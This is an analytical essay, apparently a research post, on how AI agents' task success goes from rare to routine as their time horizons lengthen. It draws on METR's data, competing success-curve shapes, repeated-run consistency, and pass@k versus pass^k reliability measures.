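which is exactly METR's logistic curve. If strength is simply proportional to time, β is 1 and the transition takes 6.3 doublings (computed). According to the post, the extra parameter may be needed because measurements of task length are noisy. It also points out that ratings in games such as Hex and Dota 2 have risen in a similar way as developers used more computing power for training.

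In the Bradley–Terry model, the hardest part of a task decides the outcome, whereas under constant hazard any part can. According to the post, neither model is quite right. Constant hazard leaves out agents' ability to recover from small errors, and Bradley–Terry leaves out their failures at easier parts. Agents plausibly fail in both ways, so theory alone can't determine the shape of the success curve.

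### Which shape fits best

The data rule out very few shapes for the success curve. Hamilton compared the Weibull and logistic curves using a standard score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The Weibull scored better for seven models and the logistic for another seven, while a joint analysis slightly favoured the logistic. The two curves give nearly the same horizons for success rates between 20% and 80%, where most of the information is.

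The Weibull and logistic curves diverge quickly further into the tails. Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth of the logistic's. With the typical values used here, the gap would be about sixfold at 99% but less than twofold at 90% (computed), so measuring the transition from 10% to 90% success avoids most of the difference. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at failure rates near 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, while METR's suite has 228.

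In METR's March 2026 comparison, a logistic curve with one slope shared across models predicted best. The Weibull, most versions of the logistic curve with separate slopes, and a local smoothing method that assumes no particular formula all did about equally well behind it. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shape, because the Weibull had a separate κ for each model, so sharing the slope may have mattered more than the formula.

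Later work supports that reading. METR had also fitted a separate flexible curve to each model, which could only fall as tasks got longer, and these curves did no better than the common slope. Nguyen and Fithian did better than the common slope with a single flexible curve shared by all models, and they suggest that METR's version probably failed because it used separate curves.

The choice of curve still affects the transition time, because the number of doublings depends on how the curve continues beyond the measured range. Suppose an agent's 50% horizon is five times its 80% horizon, close to the average on METR's original suite. A Weibull curve through those two points gives 6.3 doublings of the horizon from 10% to 90% success, a logistic curve gives 7.4, and a Cauchy curve, which flattens much more at both ends, gives 10.4 (all computed). METR also tried the Cauchy curve, but it was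 not among the curves that fit nearly as well as the best one.

Success may also level off below 100%, because even a very capable agent occasionally fails an easy task. METR tested a ceiling of 99.5%, based on research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks about once in 100 to 200 attempts. At the typical slope, that ceiling lengthens the 10-to-90 transition only from 7.3 doublings to 7.4, while a ceiling of 95% would lengthen it to 8.3 (both computed). With a ceiling of 90% or lower, success would never become routine by this definition, however long the horizon grew.

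*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) covers a different kind of task, mathematical problems from an online collection that people solve with a mixture of insight and programming. It includes 3,840 attempts at 50 problems by 26 combinations of model and settings, and takes human time from the five fastest people to solve each problem. Constant-hazard and logistic curves fitted to the results give similar 50% horizons, at 4.07 and 4.28 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 2.95 and 3.38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

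The constant-hazard fits look good, with a median R² of 0.92 across the 22 combinations that had enough data. But each fit uses only six groups of problems and leaves out any group with no successes, so the fits provide little information about the hard end, where a transition begins. Holmes and Schmitt add that a Project Euler problem often depends on finding one mathematical idea, after which there is little left to get wrong. A good exponential fit is therefore weak evidence that mistakes accumulate over a long chain of steps.

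They agree at 50%, but their curves differ in shape. For the open-weight model GLM 5.1, constant hazard implies an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes, while the logistic fit gives 25 minutes. Applying the shortcut for logistic curves to the study's published horizons gives between 2.2 and 5.3 doublings for the 17 models tested without extra problem-solving software, with a median of 3.3 (computed). These curves are much steeper than those on METR's suite, and most are steeper than constant hazard implies. One reason may be that the problems all have the same format, while METR's tasks range from choosing a file to training a machine learning model.

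The steepness is also uncertain, partly because it depends on how the study measures human time. Using the fastest 50 solvers instead of the fastest five raises the estimate for GPT-5.4 from 5.3 doublings to 8.3, but lowers the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 4.5 to 4.3 (computed). Another reason is that only three or four problems were longer than the strongest models' 50% horizons.

### What the choice costs for one model

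The estimate can depend on the choice of curve. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2 across the methods that METR considered reasonable. The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons determines the number of doublings, and METR's note contains enough figures to calculate this ratio for several curves.

The model's own logistic slope gave 10.7 doublings, or 43 months. Adding the 99.5% ceiling lowers this to 9.9 doublings. A Weibull curve gives 9.0 doublings, or 36 months. Its κ is about 0.49, below the range Hamilton found for leading models. The common logistic slope gives 7.6 doublings, or 30 months (all computed). The choice of curve changes the estimate by about a year, although all of them describe the same runs by the same model.

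The longer estimates are less reliable because they come from curves fitted to Opus 4.6 alone, which a few failures on very short tasks can flatten. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, the model's own logistic slope gave 9.7 doublings, the Weibull 8.2 and the common slope 7.7 (computed). The first two estimates each changed by about a doubling, while the third barely changed. For tasks like METR's, the best-supported range is 7 to 8 doublings, which includes the estimates from both the common logistic slope and a Weibull curve with Ord's typical κ.

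The table below gives the number of doublings for each shape, with the months calculated for a four-month doubling time (all computed):

| Shape of the success curve | Doublings, 10% to 50% | Doublings, 50% to 90% | Total, N | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 1.7 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 18 |
| Weibull, κ = 0.9 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.9 | 20 |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 30 |
| Weibull, fitted to Opus 4.6 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 9.0 | 36 |
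| Logistic, GPT-5.4 on Project Euler | 2.6 | 2.6 | 5.3 | 21 |
| Logistic, typical slope on METR's original suite | 3.6 | 3.6 | 7.3 | 29 |
| Logistic, common slope on Time Horizon 1.1 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.6 | 30 |
| Logistic, Opus 4.6's own slope | 5.3 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 43 |

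## One task and the average task of its length

Every success curve so far is an average. METR pools an agent's runs on many tasks and fits one curve to them, so a 50% success rate at four hours describes four-hour tasks as a group. The agent might have an even chance on each task, or it might always finish half of them and never finish the other half. The curve would look the same in both cases, but the agent's success rate on a particular four-hour task would change very differently as agents improved.

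*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) treats success on a single task and average success across tasks as two levels of measurement. Each task has its own success probability, estimated from repeated attempts, and the agent's overall score is the average of those probabilities. A time horizon is based only on the average.

On its results page, METR says its data falls "somewhere in between" the two extremes. GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks near that length, which take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeds in every run on about a third of the tasks, fails in every run on another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

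### Ten tasks that switch one at a time

A toy example shows why this matters for the transition time. Suppose that ten tasks each take a person four hours, and that agents need only six months to go from 10% to 90% success on any one of them. Some of the tasks are harder than others. Agents reach 50% on the easiest in month 2, on the next easiest in month 6, and so on every four months until they reach 50% on the hardest in month 38. If each task's log-odds rise in a straight line, the ten tasks develop like this (all computed):

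| Month | Tasks at 90% or more | Tasks between 10% and 90% | Tasks at 10% or less | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 10% |
| 12 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 30% |
| 20 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| 28 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 70% |
| 36 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 90% |

The average success rate across the ten tasks takes 32 months to rise from 10% to 90%, more than five times the six months each task takes on its own. Most of that time comes from the gap in difficulty between the easiest task and the hardest. If all ten were equally hard, the average would also take six months.

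The average is also a poor guide to the success rate on any one task. In month 4 the average is 10%, but agents finish the easiest task 81% of the time, the next easiest 19%, and the other eight almost never. Finding out whether a particular task has started its transition requires running an agent on it several times.

The 29-month estimate for METR's tasks comes from an average curve, so it corresponds to the 32 months in this example. The transition is shorter for a single real task, and how much shorter depends on the difficulty spread, which is how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty for agents.

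### How much difficulty varies at a given length

In METR's repository experiment, for example, three of the issues took outside contractors between 69 and 93 minutes, though the contractor on the 69-minute issue worked on a slightly different version. Maintainers graded the solutions from 0 to 1. Kwa and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet got full marks on one issue in all five attempts, averaged 0.45 on another, and scored zero on the third in all 11 attempts. The third issue only required adding simple comments to ten Python files, and maintainers found it the easiest of all.

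In a February 2026 reanalysis of METR's data, Jonas Moss measured how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length across the whole suite. He treated a task's difficulty as depending partly on its length and partly on a random component that is the same for all models. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is about as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long, so a one-hour task would be about as hard as a typical task of nearly five hours. At two standard deviations, the factor is more than 20.

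Length alone is a poor guide to when a particular task will become routine. A 4.7-fold difference in length is 2.2 doublings of the horizon, or about 9 months at a four-month doubling time (computed). If difficulty follows a bell curve, as Moss assumed, roughly a third of tasks would reach 50% success more than 9 months before or after the date their length suggests.

Some of this spread comes from errors in the lengths. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* points out that METR's data list the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. These labels are probably wrong, and they would make length look like a poor predictor of difficulty if an agent succeeded on the easy version and failed on the hard one.

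METR estimated in its March 2026 note that about 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, and 80% of individual timed attempts within a factor of three. If Moss's spread applies equally to all tasks, errors of this size would account for nearly half of its variance on tasks with estimated lengths, but only about an eighth on tasks that two people have completed (computed). Barry, a statistician who works with METR, made a similar point in reply to Moss. Because Moss used one spread for both kinds of task, the noise in the estimates made difficulty look more variable than it is.

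A task that is unusually hard or easy for its length and a task whose length is mislabeled have the same effect on the transition time. Both go from rare to routine success earlier or later than expected from their labeled length, so the average success rate over many such tasks rises more slowly than the success rate on any one of them.

Nguyen and Fithian find that length predicts difficulty fairly well on METR's suite, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where the relationship is flat. The link can be much weaker on other benchmarks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark in which agents operate ordinary computer programs, sorted its tasks by how long they take people. Of the tasks that take over two hours, 76% were hard for agents, but so were 44% of those that take under 30 minutes. Short tasks stayed hard when they required closely timed reactions to what the agent saw, or checking several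 kinds of media.

In a January note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa mentions an even weaker relationship between task length and success. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a collection of freelance software jobs with real payments. The price should roughly reflect an engineer's hours, and Kwa says he still doesn't know why it fails to predict success. On work like this, an average curve would mostly reflect the mix of easy and hard jobs and would be of little use for estimating how long any one job takes to go from rare to routine success.

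### Typical and marginal horizons

Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, so an 80% horizon can be defined in two ways, which Moss called typical and marginal. The typical horizon is the length at which an agent finishes a task of average difficulty 80% of the time. The marginal horizon is the length at which it finishes a randomly chosen task 80% of the time. The two are equal at 50%, where easier-than-average tasks offset harder ones. At 80%, the marginal horizon is shorter because success on easy tasks is already near 100%, so they can't raise the average as much as hard tasks lower it.

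In Moss's model, the typical and marginal horizons differ by about a factor of ten or more. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, he put the typical 80% horizon at 21 minutes and the marginal one at less than a minute. METR's published figure was about 15 minutes.

Moss first described METR's horizons as roughly typical, and these numbers seem to support that. But Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to marginal, and Barry agreed after discussing it with him. METR fits its curve to every run on every task, so the mix of easy and hard tasks at each length flattens the curve even though the formula has no term for difficulty. Moss then withdrew his claim that the method was typical, though he doubted that it was quite marginal either. Their numbers still differ. Barry also calculated marginal 80% horizons, using his own model, and for recent leading models his were about twice METR's figures, while Moss's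 were far below METR's.

Kwa and Barry are right about what the curve represents, so 7.3 doublings is the number needed to raise the average success rate on tasks of one length from 10% to 90%. That figure is relevant for a company that wants to hand over all its day-long tasks, but someone with one specific task needs the steeper curve for that task.

Moss's spread gives a rough idea of how much steeper it is. Imagine that each run has a tipping point, the length beyond which the agent would have failed. On METR's average curve, with a slope of 0.87, these tipping points have a standard deviation of 3.0 doublings. Differences between tasks contribute 2.2 of that if Moss is right. Independent sources of spread add as squares, so the remainder is

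√(3.0² − 2.2²) ≈ 2.0 doublings.

A logistic curve with this narrower spread takes 4.9 doublings to go from 10% to 90% success, or about 20 months at a four-month doubling time (computed). If one standard deviation of difficulty were only a threefold change in length, it would take 6.2 doublings, or 25 months. The calculation is rough because it takes the spread from one statistical model and the slope from another. The spread also includes errors in task lengths, which is correct here because those errors flatten METR's average curve too.

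### Repeated runs mostly agree

Repeated runs of one agent on one task give more direct evidence. If the agent has a 50% chance of success, eight runs will all have the same result less than 1% of the time. This rises to 43% of the time at a 90% chance of success, and 92% at a 99% chance (all computed). Frequent agreement between runs therefore suggests that the agent either almost always succeeds or almost always fails on most tasks.

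Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures. If the fitted average curve gave the right success rate for every task and runs were independent, the share would be about 60%. Even that share is high, because many tasks are much shorter or longer than the agent's horizon.

METR has tried a version of its curve in which runs on the same task share a success rate, but it assumed a correlation of only 0.1 between them. At that correlation, eight runs on a task with a 50% chance of success would all succeed or all fail about 4.5% of the time (computed). GPT-5's runs all succeeded or all failed on about two-thirds of the tasks near its horizon, so the true correlation must be much higher, at least for tasks of that length.

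Unanimous runs don't prove that a task's success rate is exactly 0% or 100%. An agent with a 92% chance of success would still succeed eight times out of eight about half the time (0.92^8 ≈ 0.51). But 92% is already past the threshold for routine success.

In other tests, agents that could solve a task often failed to do so consistently, according to Princeton's *Key Findings*. The researchers took tasks from a general assistant benchmark and a customer service simulation, ran each one five times with reworded instructions, and also introduced faults into the tools, according to AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*. METR gives its agents identical instructions every time, which should make their runs agree more. The high agreement in METR's data may therefore overstate how predictable an agent would be when users describe the same task in different words.

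### What repeated runs reveal about a single task

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, worked out how to turn this agreement into an estimate of how steep the curve for a single task is. His own aim was to find out whether the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. The November preprint has not been peer reviewed. Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation and wrote the code, and that he checked the proofs and results himself.

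In his model, an agent's chance of finishing a particular task is

p = e^(−Z × (t/s)^k).

Here t is the task's length, s is a length that measures how capable the agent is, and Z is larger for harder tasks. The shape k determines how steeply success falls with length among tasks with the same Z. Each task has a Weibull curve, and averaging these curves over Z gives the published average curve.

Zhao proved that the average curve doesn't determine k. Mixing easy and hard tasks flattens the average, so a flat average could come from flat curves on tasks of similar difficulty or from steep curves on tasks of very different difficulty. A logistic average curve with slope β is consistent with any k of at least β, given the right mixture of difficulties. For the typical slope of 0.87, k could be 0.87 or any larger number.

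This undermines Ord and Hamilton's conclusion, from their Weibull fits, that an agent's risk of failure falls as it works through a task. When Zhao simulated agents with a constant risk on tasks of varying difficulty, the ordinary fit gave a κ of 0.53, which would usually be read as a steeply falling risk. Ord had noted that this could happen in his original paper on half-lives, but a fit to single runs could not rule it out.

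With two runs of each task, k becomes measurable. The chance that both succeed is p², which doubles the exponent in Zhao's formula. Multiplying the length by 2^(1/k) would double it too. So, averaged over tasks,

chance of two successes at length t = chance of one success at length 2^(1/k) × t.

Requiring two successes is therefore like requiring one success on a task 1/k doublings longer, or twice as long if k is 1. The more often the two runs have the same outcome, the larger k is and the smaller the shift. If the agent always succeeds or always fails on each task, the second run always repeats the first and the shift is zero.

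Zhao did not calculate how long it takes for one task to go from rare to routine success. That step is an inference from his model, and it assumes that each task keeps the same Z for successive models, so that the tasks that are hard for today's agents are also hard for their successors. It also assumes that k stays the same and only s grows. The number of doublings is then the same as for any Weibull curve:

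N = 4.45 / k.

The following table applies this to an agent whose average curve has the typical slope of 0.87. In every row, the average success rate takes 7.3 doublings, or 29 months, to rise from 10% to 90%. All figures in months assume a four-month doubling time.

| Within-task shape k | Chance that two runs both succeed, at the 50% horizon | Doublings for one task | Months for one task |
|---|---|---|---|
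| 0.87 (the lowest possible) | 33% | 5.1 | 20 |
| 1 | 35% | 4.4 | 18 |
| 2 | 43% | 2.2 | 9 |
| 4 | 46% | 1.1 | 4 |
| Every task certain or hopeless | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Even the top row is well below 7.3 doublings. In Zhao's model, the average can be logistic only if tasks differ in difficulty, so one task always takes at least 30% less time than the average to go from rare to routine success (computed). How much less depends on the repeated runs.

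Zhao estimated 1/k for each model from METR's public run data. He counted a model as leading if its 50% horizon was at least 100 minutes in his own fit. The last two columns here are computed:

| Runs used | Models | Median 1/k | Doublings for one task | Months, if D is 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time Horizon 1.1, leading models | 10 | 0.52 | 2.3 | 9 |
| Original suite, leading models | 5 | 0.39 | 1.7 | 7 |
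| Time Horizon 1.1, all models | 20 | 0.66 | 2.9 | 12 |
| The same, only tasks that METR timed | 20 | 0.78 | 3.5 | 14 |
| The same, only tasks with estimated times | 13 | 0.98 | 4.4 | 17 |

For the leading models, one task would take about 9 months to go from rare to routine success, less than a third of the time the average task of its length takes. Zhao mentions a similar result by Merlet Echavarría, who measured how much shorter the horizon becomes when four runs all have to succeed. Zhao converts this result to 1/k values of about 0.61 and 0.63, which correspond to 2.7 and 2.8 doublings (computed). Both studies used METR's runs, so their agreement supports the method more than it supports the data.

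The estimates for individual models are imprecise. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% interval for 1/k runs from 0.29 to 0.93, which would mean 1.3 to 4.1 doublings, or 5 to 16 months (computed).

A bigger worry is that the median for all tasks together, 0.66, is lower than the median for either timed or estimated tasks alone. The two groups don't cover quite the same models, but this still suggests that combining them makes runs look more alike than they would among comparable tasks. For example, tasks with estimated lengths might be harder than timed tasks of the same nominal length. Zhao names errors in human times and the mix of tasks as possible causes but could not confirm either. On timed tasks alone, none of the ten leading models has an interval entirely below 1, so a k of 1 and a transition of 18 months remain plausible.

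Runs could also agree for reasons unrelated to the task. If METR launches several runs together and a server fails, they may all fail, and k will look too large. Zhao checked this by pairing runs that started at different times. Half of the ten leading models had enough such pairs, and their estimates changed little. For Opus 4.6, 1/k rose from 0.53 to 0.57. He found no sign of extra agreement within batches, but his test would usually miss a correlation as small as 0.1. The correlation would have to be at least 0.26 to raise 1/k to 1 for any of the leading models.

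Random errors in human times probably have the opposite effect. They increase the measured shift between one success and two, which makes the change from failure to success on a task look more gradual than it is. When Zhao corrected for this with METR's own estimate of the noise, the median for leading models fell from 0.52 to 0.43, or 1.9 doublings (computed). He treats the correction as exploratory because it would overcorrect if the errors had a different structure.

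### Shared difficulty or each model's own quirks

The 9-month figure depends on the same tasks staying hard from one model to the next. Agreement between runs of one model can't establish that. Zhao analysed each model separately, so his Z could reflect how hard a task is for agents in general or how badly it suits one particular model.

Nguyen and Fithian interpret the agreement more in the second way. Their model predicts a success rate from the task's difficulty and the agent's ability, then adds a deviation specific to that combination of agent and task. All runs of the combination share this deviation. One agent might have had more training on an obscure software library than another, or might tend to misread a certain kind of instruction. These quirks would make its runs agree with each other, but the next agent would have different ones.

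If quirks explained all the agreement, success on a fixed task could become routine with one release and disappear with the next. Suppose that a new leading model appears every four months, that each model either always or never finishes the task, and that the chance of a model always finishing it follows METR's average curve. Over the eight releases that it takes to go from 10% to nearly 90%, a model that always fails would follow one that always succeeds about once on average (computed). Lasting success would take about 29 months, as the average curve implies, even though a single release could take the task from never finished to always finished.

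Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between different models' success rates across tasks, so models largely succeed and fail on the same tasks. But the tasks in the suite range in length from a second to 30 hours, and all models do better on short tasks than on long ones. That alone would produce a high correlation, even if different models failed on different four-hour tasks.

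The repository issues are equally ambiguous. On one, GPT-4o scored zero in all five attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got full marks in all five, and o1 averaged 0.85. The jump from GPT-4o to Claude looks like a switch from impossible to routine, and o1's lower score could be a quirk or the result of one or two imperfect solutions. On four other issues, all three models scored zero or almost zero. These issues may share a difficulty that isn't reflected in their length, or they may have been too long for agents at the time.

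Moss's estimate offers a rough check because his difficulty component is the same for every model. Removing that component from the average curve left 4.9 doublings for one task, while Zhao's repeated runs suggest 2.3. Shared difficulty could explain the whole reduction to 2.3 only if one standard deviation of difficulty equaled about a sevenfold change in task length, instead of 4.7-fold (computed). The gap may mean that part of the agreement between runs came from quirks, but it is weak evidence because differences between the two statistical models could also produce it.

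If both estimates are about right, a single model's success rate on a given task is usually close to 0% or 100%, and across successive models, success on that task goes from rare to routine over about 20 months, with an occasional step backwards. Nine months is the best estimate for this transition only if quirks are negligible. The full 29 months would apply only if tasks of the same length were all equally hard apart from quirks, which is unlikely given the evidence for shared difficulty.

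METR's public data could help to settle this. The Time Horizon 1.1 release contains about 24,000 runs by many models on the same 228 tasks. Among tasks of similar length, one could measure how often two models with similar horizons both succeed or both fail on the same task. Their runs should agree almost as often as two runs by the same model if difficulty is shared, but only about as often as the tasks' lengths predict if each model's quirks dominate. A more direct test would count how often a later, stronger model fails on a task that its predecessor always completed, though each model would need enough runs to tell a real reversal from bad luck.

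To find out why success on a single task depends so steeply on length, Zhao suggests running agents repeatedly on the beginning of a task, then on longer and longer portions of it. This would show whether the risk of failure rises as an agent works or whether longer tasks are harder than their human times suggest. METR's data don't show which explanation is right, because they never include the same task at two lengths.

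## Success in one attempt, in any of several, in all of several

The rough estimate of 20 months for one task measures success in a single run, but users often need a different measure. A programmer with good tests can run an agent on the same bug until a fix passes. A company that lets an agent handle refunds needs it to get nearly every one right, because a later correct attempt doesn't undo a payment to the wrong customer. For the same agent and task, success can become routine almost three years later by the company's standard than by the programmer's.

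### Three measures and their dates

Let p be an agent's chance of finishing a particular task in one run. If runs are independent, then

chance of at least one success in k runs = 1 − (1 − p)^k

chance of success in all k runs = p^k.

Benchmarks average these chances over their tasks. Pass@k is the average chance of succeeding in at least one of k attempts, and pass^k is the average chance of succeeding in all k. When k is 1, both equal the ordinary success rate. Pass@k comes from tasks like code generation, where automatic tests can identify a working program. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where an agent has to be consistent. A language model played the customer, so the conversation varied from run to run while the request stayed the same. OpenAI's GPT-4o handled about 61% of retail requests in a single run, but only about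 25% in all eight runs.

Squaring an observed success rate tends to overstate the chance of two successes, because a lucky count gains more from squaring than an unlucky one loses. Yao and colleagues avoid this by counting combinations. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. For example, eight runs contain 28 pairs. If four of the runs succeed, both runs succeed in 6 of the pairs and at least one succeeds in 22, so pass^2 is 21% and pass@2 is 79%. Eight runs can't give an estimate for any k above eight.

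The table below shows how the dates for one task depend on the measure of success. The dates are computed by assuming that the single-run success rate rises from 10% at month 0 to 90% at month 20, that its log-odds rise linearly, and that runs are independent.

| Requirement | Single-run rate when the chance is 10% | Single-run rate when the chance is 90% | Month it reaches 10% | Month it reaches 90% |
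|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of 22 runs | 0.5% | 10% | −14 | 0 |
| Any of 4 runs | 2.6% | 44% | −6 | 9 |
| One run | 10% | 90% | 0 | 20 |
| All of 4 runs | 56% | 97% | 11 | 26 |
| All of 22 runs | 90% | 99.5% | 20 | 34 |

Requiring success in any or all of several attempts, instead of in one, moves the dates of rare and routine success much more than it changes the time between them, which falls from 20 months to 14 or 15. The estimates of when the single-run success rate reaches 0.5% and 99.5% are the least certain, because they depend on the far tails of the logistic curve.

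### Retrying until it works

At a 10% success rate, at least one of 22 independent attempts succeeds about 90% of the time, since all 22 fail with probability 0.9^22, or 9.8% (computed). The task is therefore already routine for someone who can easily retry it that many times and recognise a correct result, without the single-attempt success rate rising any further.

They would rarely need all 22 attempts. Stopping at the first success takes nine runs on average, or ten runs per success when series with no success are included (computed). *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of where agents' errors arise, adds that the cost per success must include recovering from failed attempts and reviewing them. If a person spends six minutes checking each result, the ten checks per success alone take an hour, so retrying a one-hour task saves that person no time.

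The check also has to be very accurate, because at a 10% success rate there are nine wrong results for every correct one. If the check accepts every correct result but also 5% of the wrong ones, only 69% of the results it accepts are correct. For 90% of accepted results to be correct, it can accept no more than about one in 80 wrong results (computed).

Many tasks have no such check. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested agents on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. In many failed runs, the agent made valid changes to the records and finished without an error, so its messages and tool calls did not reliably show whether it had done the job. Li and colleagues found these failures by testing the final records for every task, using tests they had written themselves and that a business would not normally have. Users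 cannot safely rely on the agent's own confidence either. Princeton's reliability researchers found that agents' stated confidence now matches their average accuracy better, but agents have not become better at telling which tasks they will get right.

Each retry must also start from the same conditions. Li and colleagues reset the databases before every attempt, and the formulas for pass@k and pass^k assume that earlier attempts leave everything unchanged. An agent that has cancelled the wrong booking can't retry under the same conditions.

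### A 10% chance on every task, or certainty on a tenth of them

Even with a perfect check and a clean reset, retrying works only if the agent has some chance of success on the task. For example, two agents could each score 10% on a set of 100 tasks, one with a 10% chance on every task and the other by always finishing the same ten and never the rest. With 22 attempts per task, the first agent would finish about 90 tasks. If it had to succeed on all four of four attempts at a task, it would probably finish none. The second agent would finish ten in both cases. These results are computed from the assumed success rates.

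The second agent may be more useful when retries aren't possible. As *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out, people can divide the work between themselves and an agent if it fails on a fixed subset of tasks, but not if it fails unpredictably.

Real agents fall between these extremes. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) shows that any variation in success rates between tasks makes pass@k lower and pass^k higher than the independent-run formulas give for the average rate. For example, suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on half its tasks and a 10% chance on the rest, for an average of 50%. With two attempts per task, it would succeed at least once on 59% of tasks and both times on 41% (computed). If its chance were 50% on every task, those figures would be 75% and 25%.

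Two benchmarks from 2026 show how much this matters. In *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 480 tasks written by investment bankers, consultants and lawyers, who estimated that the tasks take 1.8 hours on average. Each model tried each task eight times. In the study by Li and colleagues, 18 models each tried every task 20 times. The last three columns below are computed from the published pass@k and pass^k.

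| Model | Study and runs per task | Success in one run | Tasks never finished | Tasks sometimes finished | Tasks always finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Vidgen and colleagues, 8 | 23% | 60% | 29% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Vidgen and colleagues, 8 | 24% | 63% | 23% | 13% |
| Kimi-K3 | Li and colleagues, 20 | 57% | 6% | 76% | 18% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Li and colleagues, 20 | 52% | 11% | 78% | 11% |

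For GPT-5.2, eight attempts raised the share of tasks with at least one success from 23% to 40%. If all the tasks had been equally hard, the share would have reached 88% (computed). For every model, the eighth run added no more than one percentage point, and each further run adds less than the one before, so 22 attempts would have taken GPT-5.2 to 54% at most (computed).

Grading errors could make the share of tasks finished in all eight runs too small, since wrongly failing one run is enough to exclude a task. Vidgen and colleagues used a language model as the judge, and it missed 4 of 212 criteria that experts had marked as met. If such errors were independent, a perfect agent would have only about a 54% chance of getting full marks in all eight runs on a task with the average number of criteria (computed). The actual effect was probably much smaller, because the judge made no mistakes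 on the experts' own reference answers to all 480 tasks.

Retrying helps the two models in Li and colleagues' study far more, as they finish most tasks some of the time. Qwen3.8-27B's success rate rises from 52% in one run to 89% in at least one of 20. Part of the difference from GPT-5.2 comes from the number of runs, since 20 runs give a model more chances to succeed once or fail once. The tasks also differ, and probably include fewer that are completely beyond these models.

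Models with similar single-run scores can differ greatly in consistency. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of single runs, about the same as Kimi-K3, but it finished 46.9% of the tasks in all 20 runs, compared with 17.6% for Kimi-K3. On the tasks that each model didn't always finish, Astra succeeded only about 21% of the time and Kimi-K3 about 48% (computed). Retries would therefore help Kimi-K3 more, but a business could hand more tasks to Astra without needing them. Claude Opus 5 had the highest single-run score, at 66.5%, but it finished 47.5% of the tasks in all 20 runs, barely more than Astra.

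### Four successes out of four

Merlet Echavarría's October 2026 preprint makes a similar comparison of time horizons using METR's data. According to Zhao, it found that the task length at which agents have a 50% chance of succeeding in all four of four attempts was, on average, shorter than the usual single-attempt horizon by a factor of 2.33 on METR's original suite and 2.39 on Time Horizon 1.1. At these average ratios, an agent with a single-attempt horizon of 12 hours would have a four-attempt horizon of about five hours.

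A factor of 2.3 to 2.4 is about 1.2 doublings. At a four-month doubling time, agents reach a 50% chance of four successes on tasks of a given length about five months after they reach a 50% chance of one success (computed).

That delay is short because repeated runs of the same task mostly have the same outcome, as Nguyen and Fithian also found. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, the delay would be longer. Under constant hazard, four successes in a row would then be as unlikely as one success on a task four times as long, so the four-run horizon would be a quarter of the usual one, two doublings or eight months behind. With METR's logistic curve at its typical slope instead, the delay would be 2.8 doublings, or 11 months (all computed).

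In Zhao's model, requiring several successes in a row causes the same delay at every success rate. If agents had to succeed at each task four times in a row, the average success rate on tasks of one length would still take 29 months to go from 10% to 90%, but it would reach both levels five months later. Each doubling of the number of successes in a row adds about 2.5 months, so 20 out of 20 would come about 11 months after one out of one (computed). This extrapolation is uncertain because Zhao's estimates from pairs of runs differed significantly from those from groups of three for 5 of the 20 AI models on Time Horizon 1.1, and METR's six to eight runs per task are too few to test a series of 20.

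Attempts at the same task tend to agree, which makes four successes out of four more likely but retries less useful. Suppose an agent's average success rate on tasks of a given length is 10%. With the amount of agreement that Merlet Echavarría found, Zhao's model implies that four attempts per task would give at least one success on about 16% of the tasks, compared with 34% if the tasks were equally hard. Even 22 attempts would raise this only to about 21%, compared with 90% for equally hard tasks (all computed). Retrying one particular task of METR's kind therefore usually won't help, unless that task's own transition from rare to routine success has already begun.

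### Choosing the measure

Pass@k measures whether an agent can do a task at all when k is as large as the number of attempts someone could afford. It suits the search for a mathematical proof that software can verify, or for a security flaw that an attacker can confirm by exploiting it. For these tasks, the relevant date is when success first becomes possible, which is long before single runs succeed half the time.

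Pass^k is the right measure of whether people can rely on an agent, with k set to the number of times the task will come up before anyone would catch a mistake. If an agent processes 20 refunds a day and someone reviews them each evening, the agent needs a 99.5% success rate per refund to have a 90% chance of an error-free day (computed). At a 90% success rate, which counts as routine here, only about one day in eight would be error-free (computed).

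The success rate in one run suits tasks where each failure does about the same harm and the harm adds up, since it gives the expected number of failures. It is also the easiest measure to compare across models and dates, and METR uses it for its horizons.

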